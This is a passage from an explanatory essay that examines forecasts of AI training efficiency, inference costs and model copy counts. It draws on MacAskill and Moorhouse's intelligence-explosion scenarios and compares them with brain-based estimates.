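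But the brain may be far from the best possible design. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it can't reuse the same connection strengths in many places, the way some neural networks do, and can't connect directly to a computer. If the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data applied to brains, a person would need about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides. Davidson and Houlden add guesses for better data and learning methods to reach their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they call a massive remaining uncertainty.

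The 100,000× applies to training, and the room for improvement in running models could be very different. Spread over 30 years, the brain estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 10 tokens a second uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second, or 500 times less. The brain comparison therefore gives no reason to expect 100,000 times as many copies. It also doesn't show that today's models are more efficient than brains, because they can't do everything a person can. By the square-root rule, a 100,000-fold gain in training would allow about 316 times as many copies.

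Progress could also stop well before any such ceiling. A 100,000-fold gain is about 17 doublings. If progress were equally likely to stall after any number of them, it would stop after about eight on average, which is a roughly 300-fold gain in training efficiency.

### Two scenarios for the next decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives two scenarios, one with a feedback loop and one without. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that automated research would make progress accelerate.

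| Average growth per year | Current | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Training efficiency | 3× | 2× | 8× |
| Compute for running models | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Total AI research effort | at least 25× | at least 12× | at least 50× |

Over ten years, efficiency gains of 2× a year make training about 1,000 times more efficient, and gains of 8× a year make it about a billion times more efficient. The billion-fold gain is 10,000 times larger than the gap in the brain comparison, so the faster scenario requires both a loop that keeps working and methods far better than the brain's. The 8× rate is an average over the decade, so most of the gain could come in a short burst.

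In their slower scenario, which has no feedback loop, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that training compute grows another 10,000-fold before it runs into limits on power and other resources. The scenario is therefore not a forecast for fixed chips. In the past, efficiency improved about 5.4× for every tenfold increase in compute. Four such increases give 5.4⁴, or roughly 850×, which they round up to 1,000×. If the stock of chips stopped growing, this calculation would give no efficiency gain, although researchers would presumably still find some.

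The essay also considers the decade after AI matches the combined research effort of all humans. Its conservative version assumes no feedback loop and no growth in training compute, yet training efficiency improves 2.5× a year, faster than the 2× in the scenario where training compute keeps growing. The essay doesn't explain the difference. Compute for running models doubles each year, so research effort grows 5× a year. In the aggressive version, training efficiency improves 5× a year and research effort grows 25×.

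If gains in training efficiency carry over one for one to running a model, a fixed stock of chips could run about 1,000 times as many copies of a model of fixed ability after ten years of 2× annual gains, and about a billion times as many after ten years of 8× annual gains. Under the square-root rule, the same chips could run about 32 times and 32,000 times as many.
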